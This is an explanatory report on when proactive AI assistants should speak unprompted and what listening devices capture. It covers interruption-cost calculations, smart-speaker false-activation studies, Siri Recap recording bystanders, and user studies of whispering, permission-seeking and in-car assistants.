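These numbers are invented for illustration. A day has 200 moments when the assistant could speak, and its owner would want it to at 5 of them. Its detector catches 80% of the useful moments and wrongly fires on 5% of the rest, so it makes 4 useful remarks and 9.75 unwanted ones (5% of 195). If each useful remark adds B = 10 and each unwanted one subtracts C = 2, the day's score is 40 − 19.5, or +20.5.

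There are 39 useless moments for every useful one, so a detector that wrongly speaks at only 5% of the useless moments still makes more than twice as many unwanted remarks as useful ones. The owner still benefits overall because 29% of the remarks are useful, above the 17% threshold. If B is 1, the threshold rises to 67% and the same assistant scores 4 − 19.5, or −15.5.

| How the assistant behaves | Useful remarks | Unwanted remarks | Score at B = 10 | Score at B = 1 |
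|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never speaks unasked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Speaks at every opportunity | 5 | 195 | −340 | −385 |
| Catches 80%, wrongly fires on 5% | 4 | 9.75 | +20.5 | −15.5 |
| Catches 40%, wrongly fires on 15% | 2 | 29.25 | −38.5 | −56.5 |

An assistant that never speaks unasked scores zero, because B and C measure the difference from silence. Silence is the best policy when every alternative scores below zero, as in the right-hand column. But at B = 10 a perfect assistant would score 50, and banning unprompted speech means losing whatever part of that 50 a real assistant could achieve.

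### When the machine senses less

The last row of the table shows what can happen when the assistant has less information. Suppose a law or a cautious owner takes away its microphone or camera, and the weaker detector catches 40% of the useful moments and wrongly fires on 15% of the rest. At B = 10 the score drops from +20.5 to −38.5, so the owner gains privacy but the assistant becomes more annoying.

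The score doesn't have to fall that far. If the software estimated its own reliability correctly, few moments would clear the threshold, so it would mostly stay quiet and score near zero. The large drop comes from cutting the sensing without reducing how often the software speaks. Anyone who restricts what a talking assistant can sense also has to consider how often it may talk.

The measurements of how much a microphone helps are old and come from small studies. Fogarty, Hudson and Lai, in *Examining the Robustness of Sensor-Based Statistical Models of Human Interruptibility* (2004), put microphones, motion detectors, and door and phone switches in the offices of ten people at a corporate research laboratory. At random moments, a loudspeaker prompted each of them to rate how interruptible they were from 1 to 5. One intern found this so annoying that she asked the researchers to remove the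 sensors. Of the 975 answers, about 30% were a 5, meaning "highly non-interruptible". The researchers then trained statistical models to recognize these moments, with and without the microphone.

| Group | Bad moments | Misjudged as acceptable, with microphone | Misjudged as acceptable, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 managers | 63 | 12 | 35 |
| 5 researchers | 156 | 61 | 86 |
| 3 interns | 73 | 46 | 52 |

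The managers' model lost the most, probably because managers were busy when they were talking to people. Its overall accuracy fell from 87.7% to 81.6%, but that difference is based on two people and isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Overall accuracy barely changed for the other groups, but only because the models without a microphone also wrongly labeled fewer good moments as bad, which doesn't help someone whose speaker talks over a phone call. The figures can't be used directly in the example because these models judge only whether a moment is bad, while a talking assistant also has to judge whether its remark is useful.

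Apart from the spoken ratings, the software in this study stored no audio and logged only when sound in the office started and stopped. A rule against storing or transmitting conversations would not have affected these models, but a rule against capturing sound would have removed the audio signal they used.

Horvitz and Apacible, in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption* (2003), found a smaller effect from removing sound and video. They filmed office workers for five hours each and had them label stretches of the recording as low, medium or high in the cost of interruption. For one person, a model using all the data identified the right level 73% of the time, and a model without sound or video 69%. For another, the figures were 64% and 63%. Both models still had the person's calendar and a log of their typing, mouse movements and open programs. A kitchen speaker has no keyboard to monitor,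 so it would probably lose more accuracy without sound and video.

### A quieter option

LookOut could also ask before acting. Horvitz adds a third line to his graph for asking, which gives two thresholds. Below the lower one the system does nothing, above the upper one it acts, and in between it asks. For software that opens windows on a screen, asking can prevent a mistake with little disruption. Asking helps a smart speaker much less, because the question itself interrupts.

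A speaker can also show a light or send a text message, which disturbs the owner less than speech. Suppose a message is worth 7 points when wanted, since the owner may see it late, and loses 0.2 points when unwanted. The speaker should then send a message rather than stay silent if p is above 0.03, and speak instead only if p is above 0.38. Without the message option, speech was justified above 0.17.

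With the stronger detector, sending messages scores 28 − 1.95, or about +26, which is better than speaking. With the weaker detector, it scores 14 − 5.85, or about +8, compared with −38.5 for speaking. Quiet output can still be worthwhile with poor sensing because its mistakes do little harm. This assumes the owner can look, and a cook with wet hands or a blind person may get little from a light.

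The one example of these costs that Horvitz and Apacible publish fits this pattern. Their system ranked six interruptions for a user at work, from a telephone call, the most costly, to a small silent picture on the screen, the least. A small alert with a chime cost more than a large one without.

### People the calculation leaves out

Horvitz compares acting with doing nothing by their expected value "for the user", so the formula leaves out other people in the room. Suppose the owner's husband is in the kitchen too. He gains nothing from the remarks and loses 2 points for each one, whether or not she wanted it. The stronger detector produces 13.75 remarks a day, so he loses 27.5 points and the household's score is −7, compared with +20.5 for the owner alone. The household's score is negative whenever he loses more than about 1.5 points per remark.

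If D is the total cost of a remark to everyone else present, the threshold becomes

p* = (C + D) / (C + B)

With the husband as the only bystander, p* doubles to 0.33. With five dinner guests who each lose 2 points, D is 10 and p* is 1, so speaking only breaks even when the owner is certain to want the remark. D can be negative when a remark also helps bystanders, as "the bus leaves in ten minutes" helps everyone who is catching it.

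If a company earns the equivalent of 1 point each time its assistant speaks, and counts that alongside the owner's interests, the threshold for speaking falls from 0.17 to 0.08. At 2 points it falls to zero, and every remark counts as worth making. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a decision framework for AI agents that offer help without being asked, warns against the related mistake of automatically maximizing trust, engagement or acceptance, which are observations to interpret. An owner who keeps answering her speaker may enjoy it or may just be polite.

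The harm that sensing does to bystanders doesn't depend on how much the machine says. A watch that takes notes all day without making a sound scores zero in the table, but a colleague it listened to might still object strongly. The framework accounts for this by subtracting a penalty for lost privacy, along with its penalties for interruptions, questions and errors. But because it adds everything into one total, a large enough benefit to the owner outweighs any harm to someone else. By this formula, a salesman who gained 1,000 points from secretly recording his clients would be justified in doing so.

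*Proactive Service Agents* argues that authorization "cannot be only a soft penalty". An agent must be allowed to act before it compares costs and benefits. This requirement suits the bystander argument better than a privacy cost does, because that argument rests on consent. The calculation can then determine when a machine should speak, but not whom it may record.

### Numbers that nobody has

The worked example used invented values for B and C, but for real households someone has to measure them. Horvitz and Apacible asked people how many dollars they would pay to avoid each kind of disruption in each situation, and report that users were comfortable answering. These answers are still people's guesses about their own reactions, and experiments that record those reactions are a better source.

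The cost of an interruption also varies by time and by person. *Coordinates* (2002), another Microsoft project, let people set a default dollar cost for different times of day and days of the week. *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017), a survey of the field, cites research in which some people didn't mind interruptions at work while others found them a significant disruption. When Horvitz and Apacible tested one worker's model on another, it identified the right cost level only 28% of the time, while always guessing that person's most common level would have scored 37%. A machine therefore has to learn from its owner to suit them, which usually means more sensing.

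People differ, which is a reason to let them choose. Suppose half of all owners have B = 10 and half have B = 1. If every assistant with the stronger detector speaks, the average score is +2.5, and if none does, it is zero. If speech is off until an owner turns it on, and only the owners who benefit do so, the average is +10.25. LookOut went further and let users enter their own values or set the thresholds directly. Either method works only for people who know roughly how bad an interruption is for them, and neither helps the husband.

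Repetition is harder to handle, because the formula treats the tenth unwanted remark of the day like the first. Suppose the first subtracts 2 points and each later one subtracts half a point more than the one before. Ten of them then subtract 42.5 points instead of 20, more than the 40 points the four useful remarks add. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* that repeated bad experiences can lead people to disable proactive features altogether. An owner who does that also loses the remarks she wanted. A single remark can also subtract many points, and Miksik and colleagues, who built the talking robot, think one badly timed announcement is enough to make someone angry.

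One response is to limit how often the machine may interrupt instead of relying on its own estimates. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight language models that handled customer-service tasks by text and could ask the customer questions. It counted each question as one to three units of attention, depending on how hard it was to read and how avoidable it was. Telling the models to ask sparingly reduced the attention used by only 16%. A rule that weighed each question's expected value against the attention it would take, much as Horvitz proposed, didn't reduce it at all.

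Caps of one, two and three questions per task reduced the demand on customers' attention by 73%, 52% and 36%, respectively, while keeping 49%, 71% and 80% of the improvement from asking questions. Zhang and colleagues calculated that a cap is worthwhile if a customer values each unit of attention saved at more than about two points of task success on a 100-point scale. Because the customers were simulated and the questions were written, the percentages are weak evidence about spoken questions at home.

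The reasoning behind a cap does apply here. With a limit of three unprompted remarks a day and C = 2, the owner can't lose more than 6 points a day, however bad the detector is. If the stronger detector's three remarks were no better than its average ones, it would score about +4.5 under that limit, compared with the +20.5 it could score without one. The limit protects against larger losses when nobody has measured an owner's B, C and p.

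## Tests of what listening devices pick up

Limiting a device's unprompted remarks protects the owner's attention, but it doesn't stop the device from recording when it shouldn't. Makers of smart speakers promise that the device discards what it captures until somebody says the wake word. In 2020, two research teams tested that promise by playing hundreds of hours of speech to the speakers and counting false activations. Reporters have since tried the watches and bracelets of 2026, which are designed to capture conversation and come with different promises from their makers about limits.

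### Television played to smart speakers

In *When Speakers Are All Ears* (2020), Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues put up to seven smart speakers made by Amazon, Apple, Google and Harman Kardon in a sound-insulated cabinet. They played the speakers 134 hours of Netflix television shows, containing just over a million words, twice in the United States and twice in Britain. A camera recorded when a speaker's light came on, and the team counted the activation as false if the wake word wasn't in the subtitles around that moment.

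Across the two American rounds, Harman Kardon's Invoke, which ran Microsoft's Cortana, had 54 different false activations, an older Echo Dot set to the wake word "Echo" had 53, and Apple's HomePod had 51. Most were brief, but on the HomePod, which had the longest ones, a quarter lasted at least seven seconds and a tenth at least ten, long enough to catch a sentence or two of a private conversation. The team then replayed the clips up to ten more times. Most clips set off the speaker in fewer than a quarter of all trials, so an owner would struggle to learn which words to avoid.

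In February 2020, Abril's article *Smart speakers can mistakenly record audio nearly 20 times per day* reported an average from preliminary findings by Dubois and colleagues, who replaced those findings in July after improving their analysis. The highest rate for any one device in their published paper is 0.95 false activations an hour, for an Echo Dot during the series Riverdale.

Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, played more varied speech to 11 speakers from eight manufacturers. They used 13 samples of 24 hours each, taken from television series, newscasts, recordings used to train speech recognition, and recordings of real dinner parties. They played each sample twice in a soundproof chamber, then replayed every clip that seemed to trigger a speaker ten times to confirm it. Two people then checked that nobody in the clip had said the wake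 word or a related word such as "Alexander".

| Wake word | Confirmed false triggers in 312 hours | Of these, during 24 hours of dinner parties |
|---|---|---|
| Cortana | 198 | 1 |
| Alexa | 100 | 1 |
| Computer | 80 | 3 |
| Amazon | 67 | 10 |
| Echo | 43 | 0 |
| OK Google or Hey Google | 23 | 7 |
| Hey Siri | 9 | 1 |

Many triggers sounded like the wake word, such as "a lesson" for "Alexa" and "a city" for "Hey Siri". A car horn in The Simpsons also woke Alexa, but about six hours of recorded noise without speech did not activate any of the speakers.

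Dubois and colleagues found about 13 times as many false activations per hour of audio on Apple's HomePod as Schönherr and colleagues did. Differences in method probably explain some of the gap. Schönherr's team dropped any trigger that never recurred in ten replays, and Dubois's team counted "Siri" without the "Hey" as a false activation. Apple may also have changed the software between the tests. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of how often a HomePod activates by mistake.

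Anyone can repeat a test that uses recorded audio, and Schönherr's team published more than a thousand verified triggers for that purpose. But the loudspeaker stood about a meter from the devices, and few people have a television playing that close to their speaker around the clock. The dinner party recordings, which are closer to ordinary life, produced fewer triggers than most of the other samples. The researchers attribute this to fewer words being spoken, but "Amazon" and the Google phrases did comparatively badly on these recordings.

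### A year in one household

Alexa's 100 triggers in 312 hours work out at 0.32 an hour. If a family has the television on, or talks near the speaker, for four hours a day, the speaker would activate falsely about 468 times a year at that rate, or nine times a week.

That estimate is probably too high, because the researchers counted a clip if it triggered the speaker in either of two playings. If every clip triggered it only once, the figure falls to 234. At the dinner-party rate of one trigger in 24 hours, it would be about 61, though one trigger is too few to give a reliable rate. A speaker listening for "Hey Siri" for the same four hours a day would be triggered about 42 times.

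The amount of sound a false activation sends depends on whether Amazon's servers accept it. The servers check for the wake word again with a more powerful recognizer than the one in the speaker, and in Schönherr's tests checks of this kind stopped roughly half of the false triggers, depending on the wake word. A rejected trigger has still uploaded one or two seconds of sound, and an accepted one can easily upload ten seconds or more. With 468 activations, half of them accepted at ten seconds each, Amazon would receive around 45 minutes of the family's sound in a year. That is a tiny share of 1,460 hours, but neither the family nor its guests choose which minutes are sent.

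These numbers describe speakers from 2020, and nobody appears to have published a comparable test of current ones. *Reject or Not?* (2025), a paper on smart-home assistants, gives a newer figure of 1.8 to 3.4 errors a day in homes for the three leading brands, but it attributes this only to "surveys" and is unclear about which kind of error it means.

### False and missed activations

Schönherr and colleagues gained full access to the software of a first-generation Echo and saw how Amazon balanced false and missed activations. The software scores sounds from 0 to 1 by how closely they resemble the wake word, and a score above 0.57 activates the speaker. While the Echo is playing music or in a call, the threshold drops to 0.43, presumably because the owner's voice is then harder to pick out. The lower threshold makes the speaker easier to interrupt but easier to set off by mistake.

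A device can also fail to respond to its wake word. In the television tests, the subtitles showed the word "computer" 60 times, but an Echo Dot set to that wake word activated on only 12 of them. Dubois and colleagues suspect that Amazon tries to ignore the word in ordinary sentences, so the device may have been right not to activate on some of the other 48.

Newer measurements show that the trade-off can be steep. For *Not All Speech Is Intent* (2026), the Samsung researchers Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav collected 3,667 activations of a commercial voice assistant, of which human reviewers had labeled 1,309 as unintended. A language model estimated the probability that each activation was unintended, and the assistant ignored the activation if the estimate reached a threshold. A second version also learned from how people had reacted to earlier mistakes, for instance by saying "stop" or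 by repeating a request that the assistant had ignored. The table covers genuine requests made under difficult conditions, such as background noise or unclear pronunciation.

| Filter | Threshold for ignoring | Unintended activations let through | Genuine requests ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.85 | 44.7% | 21.0% |
| Basic | 0.90 | 74.6% | 10.9% |
| Learning from reactions | 0.85 | 56.8% | 6.8% |
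| Learning from reactions | 0.90 | 59.3% | 6.5% |

Raising the threshold from 0.85 to 0.90 halved the number of genuine requests that the basic filter ignored, but the filter then let through three-quarters of the unintended activations instead of fewer than half. At 0.90, a filter that learned from reactions did better than the basic filter on both measures. At 0.85, it ignored far fewer requests than the basic filter but let through more unintended activations. The learning filter's results somewhat overstate its accuracy, because the test included some of the cases it had learned from. The percentages can't be converted into mistakes per day, because they describe a labeled collection of activations, not a period of use.

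This filter runs after the assistant has transcribed what somebody said, so it reduces unprompted speech and leaves unprompted sensing as it was.

Better filtering may also require more information about the people in the room. Saraswat and colleagues say their system stores only abstract patterns, on the device, and keeps no audio or transcripts. In Dubois's study, several clips that had reliably set off the Echo Dots in November rarely did so in February. The team suspected that Amazon was adapting its detection to what the devices had picked up, perhaps by building voice profiles, but couldn't confirm it.

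### Speech meant for someone else

A device without a wake word needs another way to decide whether somebody is talking to it. Engineers call this addressee detection, and it relies on cues such as tone of voice and wording. They often report its accuracy as an equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where the system misses requests as often as it accepts speech not meant for it. *Selective Attention System (SAS)* (2026) lists earlier systems with equal error rates of 5.2% and 6.5%.

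Even a low error rate can produce many false responses, because most of what people say at home isn't meant for a machine. Suppose a family says 1,000 things a day within range of the device and means 20 of them for it. With an error rate of 5.2%, the device would correctly accept 19 and wrongly accept 51, so nearly three-quarters of its responses would be to speech not meant for it. A wake word avoids much of this problem by having people mark their requests.

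A device that is unsure whether someone is speaking to it can also ask, as Alexa+ does with "Is that for me?" If the owner was talking to her husband, the question interrupts them, and Alexa has already processed what she said to him.

The newest voice models can listen while they talk (full duplex), so they have to work out mid-sentence whether speech they hear is meant for them. *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* (2025) tested this by playing the models background speech and remarks that a user had addressed to someone else. OpenAI's GPT-4o responded to 91% of the remarks meant for someone else and 93% of the background speech. Google's Gemini kept talking through 99% of the remarks meant for someone else but responded to 70% of the background speech. Another model, Sonic, responded to only 1% of the background speech.

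Developers have since reported better results for their own systems. *JoyAI-Talker* (2026) gives false response rates of 17% for talk between people and 10% for background speech. The system in *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) responded to stray speech least often of those compared. But it also responded less often than Freeze-Omni and Moshi to genuine interruptions, a trade-off that wake-word designers also face.

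Counting responses doesn't show whether a model ignored what it overheard, because a device could stay quiet during somebody's phone call and then use the contents in its next answer. *DuplexAct* (2026), a newer benchmark, has a stricter rule: a reply fails if other people's speech influenced it in any way. This rule is closer to what a bystander would care about.

### The watch in the café

Siri Recap has no wake word to mishear. Its important limit for other people is that, according to Apple, it uses signals such as speech duration and intelligibility to favor conversations the wearer takes part in over those of "people passing by". Cox (2026) tested that claim for the technology news site 404 Media in *With the New Apple Watch, Everyone Will Record What Everyone Says*. He wore a Series 12 with the beta software over the Thanksgiving weekend, with Siri Recap set to run all day, and then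 took it to a café.

The watch summarized Cox's chat with the barista, including how the barista had bought a video game cheaply. While Cox sat in a corner typing, it also summarized what the barista and other customers said to each other about their holiday plans, what some friends had done while drunk, and the city where someone's girlfriend's family lived. At home, it had captured his partner's therapy session and parts of a phone call his partner took in another room.

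Cox concludes that Apple's description doesn't match reality. But Apple promised only a preference, and the same support page says that the watch will summarize a lecturer in a quiet room, where the wearer says nothing. If the software looks for long stretches of clear speech, it would treat a silent man in a café much like a student in a lecture hall. That would explain the result without any malfunction, but it would also mean that the preference protects bystanders mainly when the wearer is talking over them. If the watch had to hear the wearer's own voice before summarizing anything, it would have excluded the customers' conversations, but it also couldn't summarize the lecture.

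The test also weakens the defense that people have always been free to remember what they hear. The summaries included details that Cox hadn't consciously heard. A friend with an excellent memory could have repeated them to him only if the friend had been listening.

A test like this can show that something happens, whatever the company says about its design, but not how often. Cox used unfinished software for a few days, deliberately left it running constantly, and had no count of the conversations the watch ignored. To get a rate, someone would have to log every conversation within range and compare the log with the summaries, ideally with several wearers in different places. Playing recorded conversations to the watch, as the 2020 teams did with smart speakers, would make the measurement easier to repeat, and a second voice could stand in for the wearer's.

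For a Wall Street Journal article published in Mint, Nicole Nguyen spent a week with the Apple Watch and Amazon's Bee bracelet. She asked people's permission to record them, so her test shows little about what the devices pick up from strangers but more about what they keep from ordinary days. They picked up office gossip and her health-insurance planning. Both were generally accurate, though they sometimes mixed up names and facts. Apple's summaries included notes such as "UPS package already labeled", which would mean little to anyone else.

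Bee's transcript was detailed enough to resolve a dispute between Nguyen and her husband, who had each made plans for the same morning, thinking the other was looking after the children. It showed that he had never said when his plans were. Bee also listed travel timing and backup child care as "active stressors" in her life, though nobody in the conversations had asked for a conclusion about her state of mind. She could check such a conclusion against the transcript. Apple's watch offers only a summary, and the company advises wearers to confirm important details with the people involved.

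Reports of other early tests of Siri Recap are less detailed. The German article *Apple Watch* reports that Victoria Song of The Verge found a short conversation wasn't enough to produce a summary. Kiến Thức's *Apple thử nghiệm Siri Recap trên watchOS với tính năng ngớ ngẩn*, from Vietnam, describes a two-week trial in which the watch summarized dialogue from YouTube and Instagram videos. After a visit to the vet, it wrongly noted that the wearer kept a rabbit. The article also says that Apple's filter for harmful content left out important information such as the risks of surgery. It doesn't name the tester, so these details need confirmation. If the watch did summarize videos, that would be like a speaker waking up during a television show.

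### What outsiders can check

All these tests relied on something visible from outside the device, such as a light, an entry in a log, a burst of network traffic or a summary on a screen. These signs can confirm that a device did something, but they are much weaker evidence that it did nothing else.

Indicator lights were fairly reliable in 2020 tests. On the Amazon and Google speakers, the camera and the companies' own activation logs agreed in at least 96% of cases. Dubois and colleagues found four activations that lit up a speaker but never appeared in the log, and for three of them the traffic suggested that the speaker had sent audio. Schönherr and colleagues decrypted their Echo's traffic and confirmed that it sent microphone sound only while its light was on. Traffic patterns suggested the same for the other speakers except Xiaomi's, which seemed to upload possible near misses with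 its light off.

A recording light helps only if people can see it and the owner hasn't tampered with it. TechRadar's *Thanks to Siri Recaps, your Apple Watch is always listening* mentions owners of Meta's glasses drilling out the light to film people secretly.

On-device processing is harder to check because devices encrypt what they send. Without breaking into the device, researchers can see where the data goes and how much there is, but not what it contains. Dubois's team recorded each speaker's traffic for a week without playing it any content, then asked it a short question at least 135 times and compared the traffic. This comparison worked well for Google's speaker but failed for the HomePod, whose background traffic sometimes exceeded what it sent while answering a question.

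Measuring traffic volume would work even less well on a device that sends text. An hour of dialogue at the average pace of the television shows in Dubois's tests contains about 7,900 words, or roughly 47 kilobytes of plain text. The HomePod's background traffic reached 146 kilobytes in a single second. A device could hide a transcript of the whole hour in that second, and an outsider measuring only volume would not notice.

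The independent checks that Apple allows on its servers begin after the phone has sent its condensed text, so they can't show whether the watch deleted the sound. If the Secure Exclave keeps everyone out, as Apple says, it protects against thieves and curious employees, but it also prevents researchers from confirming the deletion. Cox's summaries show that the system turned his partner's words into text, but not what remained in the chip afterward.

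Both teams ran their 2020 tests with the microphones on, so the results don't show whether a mute button works. An owner can press it and say the wake word, but silence shows only that the speaker isn't responding, not that its microphone is off. Researchers could play known triggers to a muted speaker for days while monitoring its light and network traffic. This would expose a careless design, though perhaps not a deceptive one. Opening the device to see whether the button cuts the microphone's circuit would be more conclusive. Schönherr and colleagues mention an earlier study in which most participants preferred to unplug the speaker, partly because they didn't trust the button.

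## Experiments with assistants that speak first

The interruption threshold depends on how much an unrequested remark helps and how much it disturbs. Several research teams have tried to find out by giving people assistants that offer help without being asked, in laboratories, in a driving simulator and at home. The experiments had at most 46 participants, and only one lasted longer than an afternoon. In some, a person did the assistant's work behind the scenes, a method called Wizard of Oz.

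### Whispered help

*LLAMAPIE* (Chen, Batchelder and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that follows a conversation and whispers one to three words to its wearer, such as a name she has forgotten. She hears them through a headset that sends sound through bone and leaves her ears free. The software ran on an Apple computer, so it could work without sending the conversation to a company's servers.

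The system uses two language models. A small one follows the transcript and, at each silence, estimates whether the wearer needs help. If so, it triggers a larger model, which writes the whisper or, if help seems unnecessary, produces nothing. The arrangement resembles the checks behind "Hey Siri".

Chen and colleagues ran both models on 100 samples from recorded practice job interviews, 1,324 turns in all. The small model triggered 222 times, and the larger one let 101 of those through. Both models also needed a record of what the assistant had already whispered. Without it, the small model triggered 530 times because it kept detecting the same need.

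The team then tested the assistant on 15 people aged 20 to 40. Each spent three to five minutes memorizing a text about a subject such as quantum mechanics or the life of an invented person, then chatted with someone who asked one easy question and two difficult ones about it. They did this without help, with the whispering assistant, and with OpenAI's GPT-4o open on a web page, with a different topic each time.

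| Help available | Correct answers | Average delay before answering | Rated disruption (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0% | 3.3 seconds | – |
| Whispering assistant | 86.7% | 4.9 seconds | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o on a web page | 88.9% | 13.4 seconds | 4.7 |

The two kinds of help were about equally good, differing by one answer in 45 (three questions for each of 15 people). But people who consulted GPT-4o kept the other person waiting much longer, and nearly all of them found it disruptive. Five participants also used GPT-4o's voice mode through the headset, which was instructed to answer in one to three words. They still took almost 12 seconds on average, and participants noted that other people could hear their questions.

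In this experiment, having to ask disturbed the conversation more than unprompted speech did. But typing into a web page or asking aloud is a clumsy way to get a one-word hint. A wearer could press a button in her pocket and hear the same whisper. Chen and colleagues simulated something like this on written dialogues by triggering the larger model at exactly the points where the script called for help. Another AI model graded the hints, and their average score rose by 0.15 on a five-point scale. The simulation overstates how well a button would work, because real people wouldn't press it at perfect moments. None of the 15 participants had a button, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of speaking first from the benefit of a short, private answer.

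The no-help condition always came first, so the wearers had more practice by the time they reached the other conditions. Practice alone is unlikely to explain a rise of 50 percentage points on a new topic. A bigger limitation is that the questions had known answers that the wearer had just read. The experiment shows that prompting helps people recall facts, but not that it improves a conversation between friends. Only the wearers gave ratings, so the ratings don't show whether the person asking the questions minded the prompting.

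### Permission to use what the assistant heard

Phones often ask for permission when an app first tries to use the camera or the owner's location, instead of when the owner installs the app. In *Runtime Permissions for Privacy in Proactive Intelligent Assistants*, Malkin, Wagner and Egelman (2022) tried this approach, called runtime permissions, with an assistant that listens to conversations.

In one experiment, 23 pairs of people who knew each other, mostly couples and relatives, planned a dinner, a weekend and a vacation over a video call. A researcher played the assistant by listening, searching the web for whatever the pair mentioned and pasting the results onto a shared screen. The suggestions, such as the weather at a destination or ticket prices, appeared silently about 5 to 25 seconds after the remark that prompted them.

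Before an app could use a detail from the conversation, the assistant rang a bell and showed a box asking, for example, whether the weather app could share the word "Hawaii". The pair answered "allow" or "deny" aloud. In the first session, which lasted five minutes, the assistant asked every time. In two more sessions of ten minutes each, the researchers tried less intrusive versions in random order. One let people choose "always allow" or "always deny" for a type of information, such as places for the weather app. The other asked once or twice per app and then behaved as if it had learned what the pair wanted.

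Everyone found it annoying to be asked every time. A slight majority preferred the version that seemed to learn, partly because the other version gave them four choices to read. Nearly half were unsure what "always allow" covered, and some thought it might let any app use the place they had just mentioned. People who liked the explicit rules tended to distrust software that made decisions for them.

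The researchers then described an assistant that approved every request automatically and let its owner review them later. Most participants preferred this to anything they had tried. This design would probably give them little protection, because only a minority had opened the review screen during the sessions, mostly out of curiosity.

The permission requests did prevent some misuse. In each session, an app unrelated to the conversation, such as one for bedtime stories, requested the last thing somebody had said. Participants refused more than three-quarters of these requests, but they mostly took them for glitches like those they knew from Siri. Few suspected an attempt to collect data. Those who approved the requests generally weren't paying attention or had got used to the permission boxes after less than half an hour with the assistant.

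People who refused an ordinary request usually did so because they didn't need the suggestion, such as directions to a place they already knew. They were thus using the privacy control to decline unneeded help. Malkin and colleagues see this as a problem for software that learns from refusals, because it can't tell whether the owner found the information too private or the help unnecessary.

The design depended on people trusting the assistant's maker with everything they said. The boxes controlled only what third-party apps could send over the network, so the assistant had already captured and interpreted the remark by the time the bell rang. Participants seemed to understand this limit. When the researchers asked them to imagine reading a credit card number aloud near the device, only one thought the permissions alone would protect it. Others said they would leave the room or unplug the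 device.

The paper's conclusions about constant listening seem inconsistent. In the interviews, only a couple of people objected to constant listening itself, and almost everyone said they would adopt an assistant like this. But according to the paper's recommendations, most participants were uncomfortable with always-on listening. They may have enjoyed the demonstration without wanting to live with the assistant. They were probably more receptive than average, since they were willing to be interviewed and recorded, and 65% already used a smart speaker.

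Malkin and colleagues recommend that an assistant listen continuously only when people turn this on for a particular conversation or a short period. The assistant could then show information on a screen without further approval, but would need approval for anything with consequences, such as a purchase. This is similar to a per-use command, except that one command covers a whole conversation. Five participants said they would forget to turn off constant listening, which is a good reason for sessions to end automatically.

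### People who played the assistant

Real assistants make mistakes about what people want, so it is hard to tell whether people dislike unprompted speech or just bad unprompted speech. A 2024 experiment tried to avoid this problem by having six of its participants, all design students, play the assistant. From a control room, they watched six other people through cameras, one at a time. They typed remarks that a speaker read aloud, and they could operate the lights, blinds, television and music. Each user spent about two and a half hours alone in a rented studio apartment, cooking, exercising, playing the guitar or watching films, and believed that the assistant was a working prototype.

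The stand-ins spoke first about 30 times per session, or once every five minutes. The stronger detector in the earlier worked example makes fewer than half as many remarks in a whole day. No user reported being annoyed. Users turned down or ignored many suggestions, but often explained later that they would want the same offer another time. When one user was looking at her phone, the assistant offered to switch off the television. She declined because she might go back to watching, but she wanted the assistant to keep asking.

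The stand-ins never operated a device without asking first, and the users approved of this even when the right action seemed obvious. When background music was drowning out one man's guitar, the stand-in offered to turn the music down. The man was pleased with the offer but said he wouldn't have wanted the assistant to do it without asking, because only he could judge how loud was too loud.

The lack of complaints is weak evidence that such a talkative assistant would be welcome at home. The researchers paid the users, who spent one session with something new and had no family in the apartment to disturb. A thoughtful person watching someone's face through four cameras can also choose a moment to speak better than most software, and few households would accept that much surveillance. The researchers told each user about the deception and then interviewed user and stand-in together. A user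 would have found it awkward to call the remarks irritating in front of the person who had typed them.

### Searching for a stain

An assistant that speaks only in reply can also fail its user. *(Computer) Vision in Action* (Rudaz, Nino Carreras and colleagues, 2026) examines footage of a blind woman in Denmark looking for a stain on her blanket. She first pointed her phone at the bed and asked ChatGPT's voice mode, which can process video from the camera. When that failed, she video-called a sighted volunteer through the app Be My Eyes.

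ChatGPT spoke only after Laura did. It described what the camera showed, she moved the phone or cleared clothes out of the way, and then she had to ask again. This happened four times. ChatGPT never suggested a better camera position, and at one point it told her that the bed looked clean and she was good to go.

The volunteer reacted to what came into view. When Laura's hand appeared on the screen, the volunteer told her to wait and then to back up a little. She had Laura touch the camera and place her hand on the blanket directly beneath it, so they both knew which spot they were talking about. Then she told Laura to move her hand to the right and said "right there" when it reached the stain.

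This evidence comes from one person, Laura, doing one task. ChatGPT always went first, and Laura was already used to working with Be My Eyes volunteers. ChatGPT may also have been unable to recognize the stain, in which case speaking sooner wouldn't have helped. Several of the volunteer's instructions required no initiative. For example, ChatGPT could have answered Laura's first question by asking her to move the camera back, and Rudaz and colleagues accept that a different voice agent might have done this. But an assistant that has to wait for a question can't say "wait" or "right there" while someone's hand is moving.

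A strict command rule would forbid those remarks, even though Laura had asked for help with the search. It makes more sense to treat her request as covering the whole task, as a driver who asks for directions expects to hear about every turn. The assistant could then speak freely until the stain was found, but it would not have permission to comment on the rest of her apartment.

Rudaz and colleagues are cautious about giving voice agents this freedom. Anyone who points something out decides what deserves attention, and blind people have fewer ways to check the description or notice what it leaves out. They leave open whether an agent should react only to what its user does, such as making a hand gesture, or also to a danger like an approaching car.

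### In the car

Drivers have to watch the road, which makes speech more useful to them than a message on a screen but also makes a badly timed remark more dangerous. Susak, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ProVoice*, studied how much initiative drivers want from a car's assistant. They gave 19 people with full or provisional licenses a virtual-reality headset, a steering wheel and pedals, and had them drive the same city route repeatedly. On each drive the assistant could step in with a new parking destination. It had five levels of initiative:

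| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The driver does the task alone |
| 1 | The driver does the task with the assistant's support |
| 2 | The assistant does it if the driver approves |
| 3 | The assistant does it unless the driver objects |
| 4 | The assistant does it |

After every drive, participants rated how mentally demanding it had been and how predictable and useful they found the assistant. A program used the ratings to choose the next version's level of initiative, alert volume, dashboard glow and symbol visibility. The method, Bayesian optimization, fits a statistical model of how ratings depend on the settings. It then tries either settings predicted to do well or settings whose results are still uncertain.

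Each driver completed 15 drives in which the program could change its level of initiative. In another 13, the level was fixed, based on a questionnaire about how much the driver tends to take the initiative in life. Mental demand fell over the drives in both parts, while ratings of predictability and usefulness rose. Those ratings started higher when the level was fixed.

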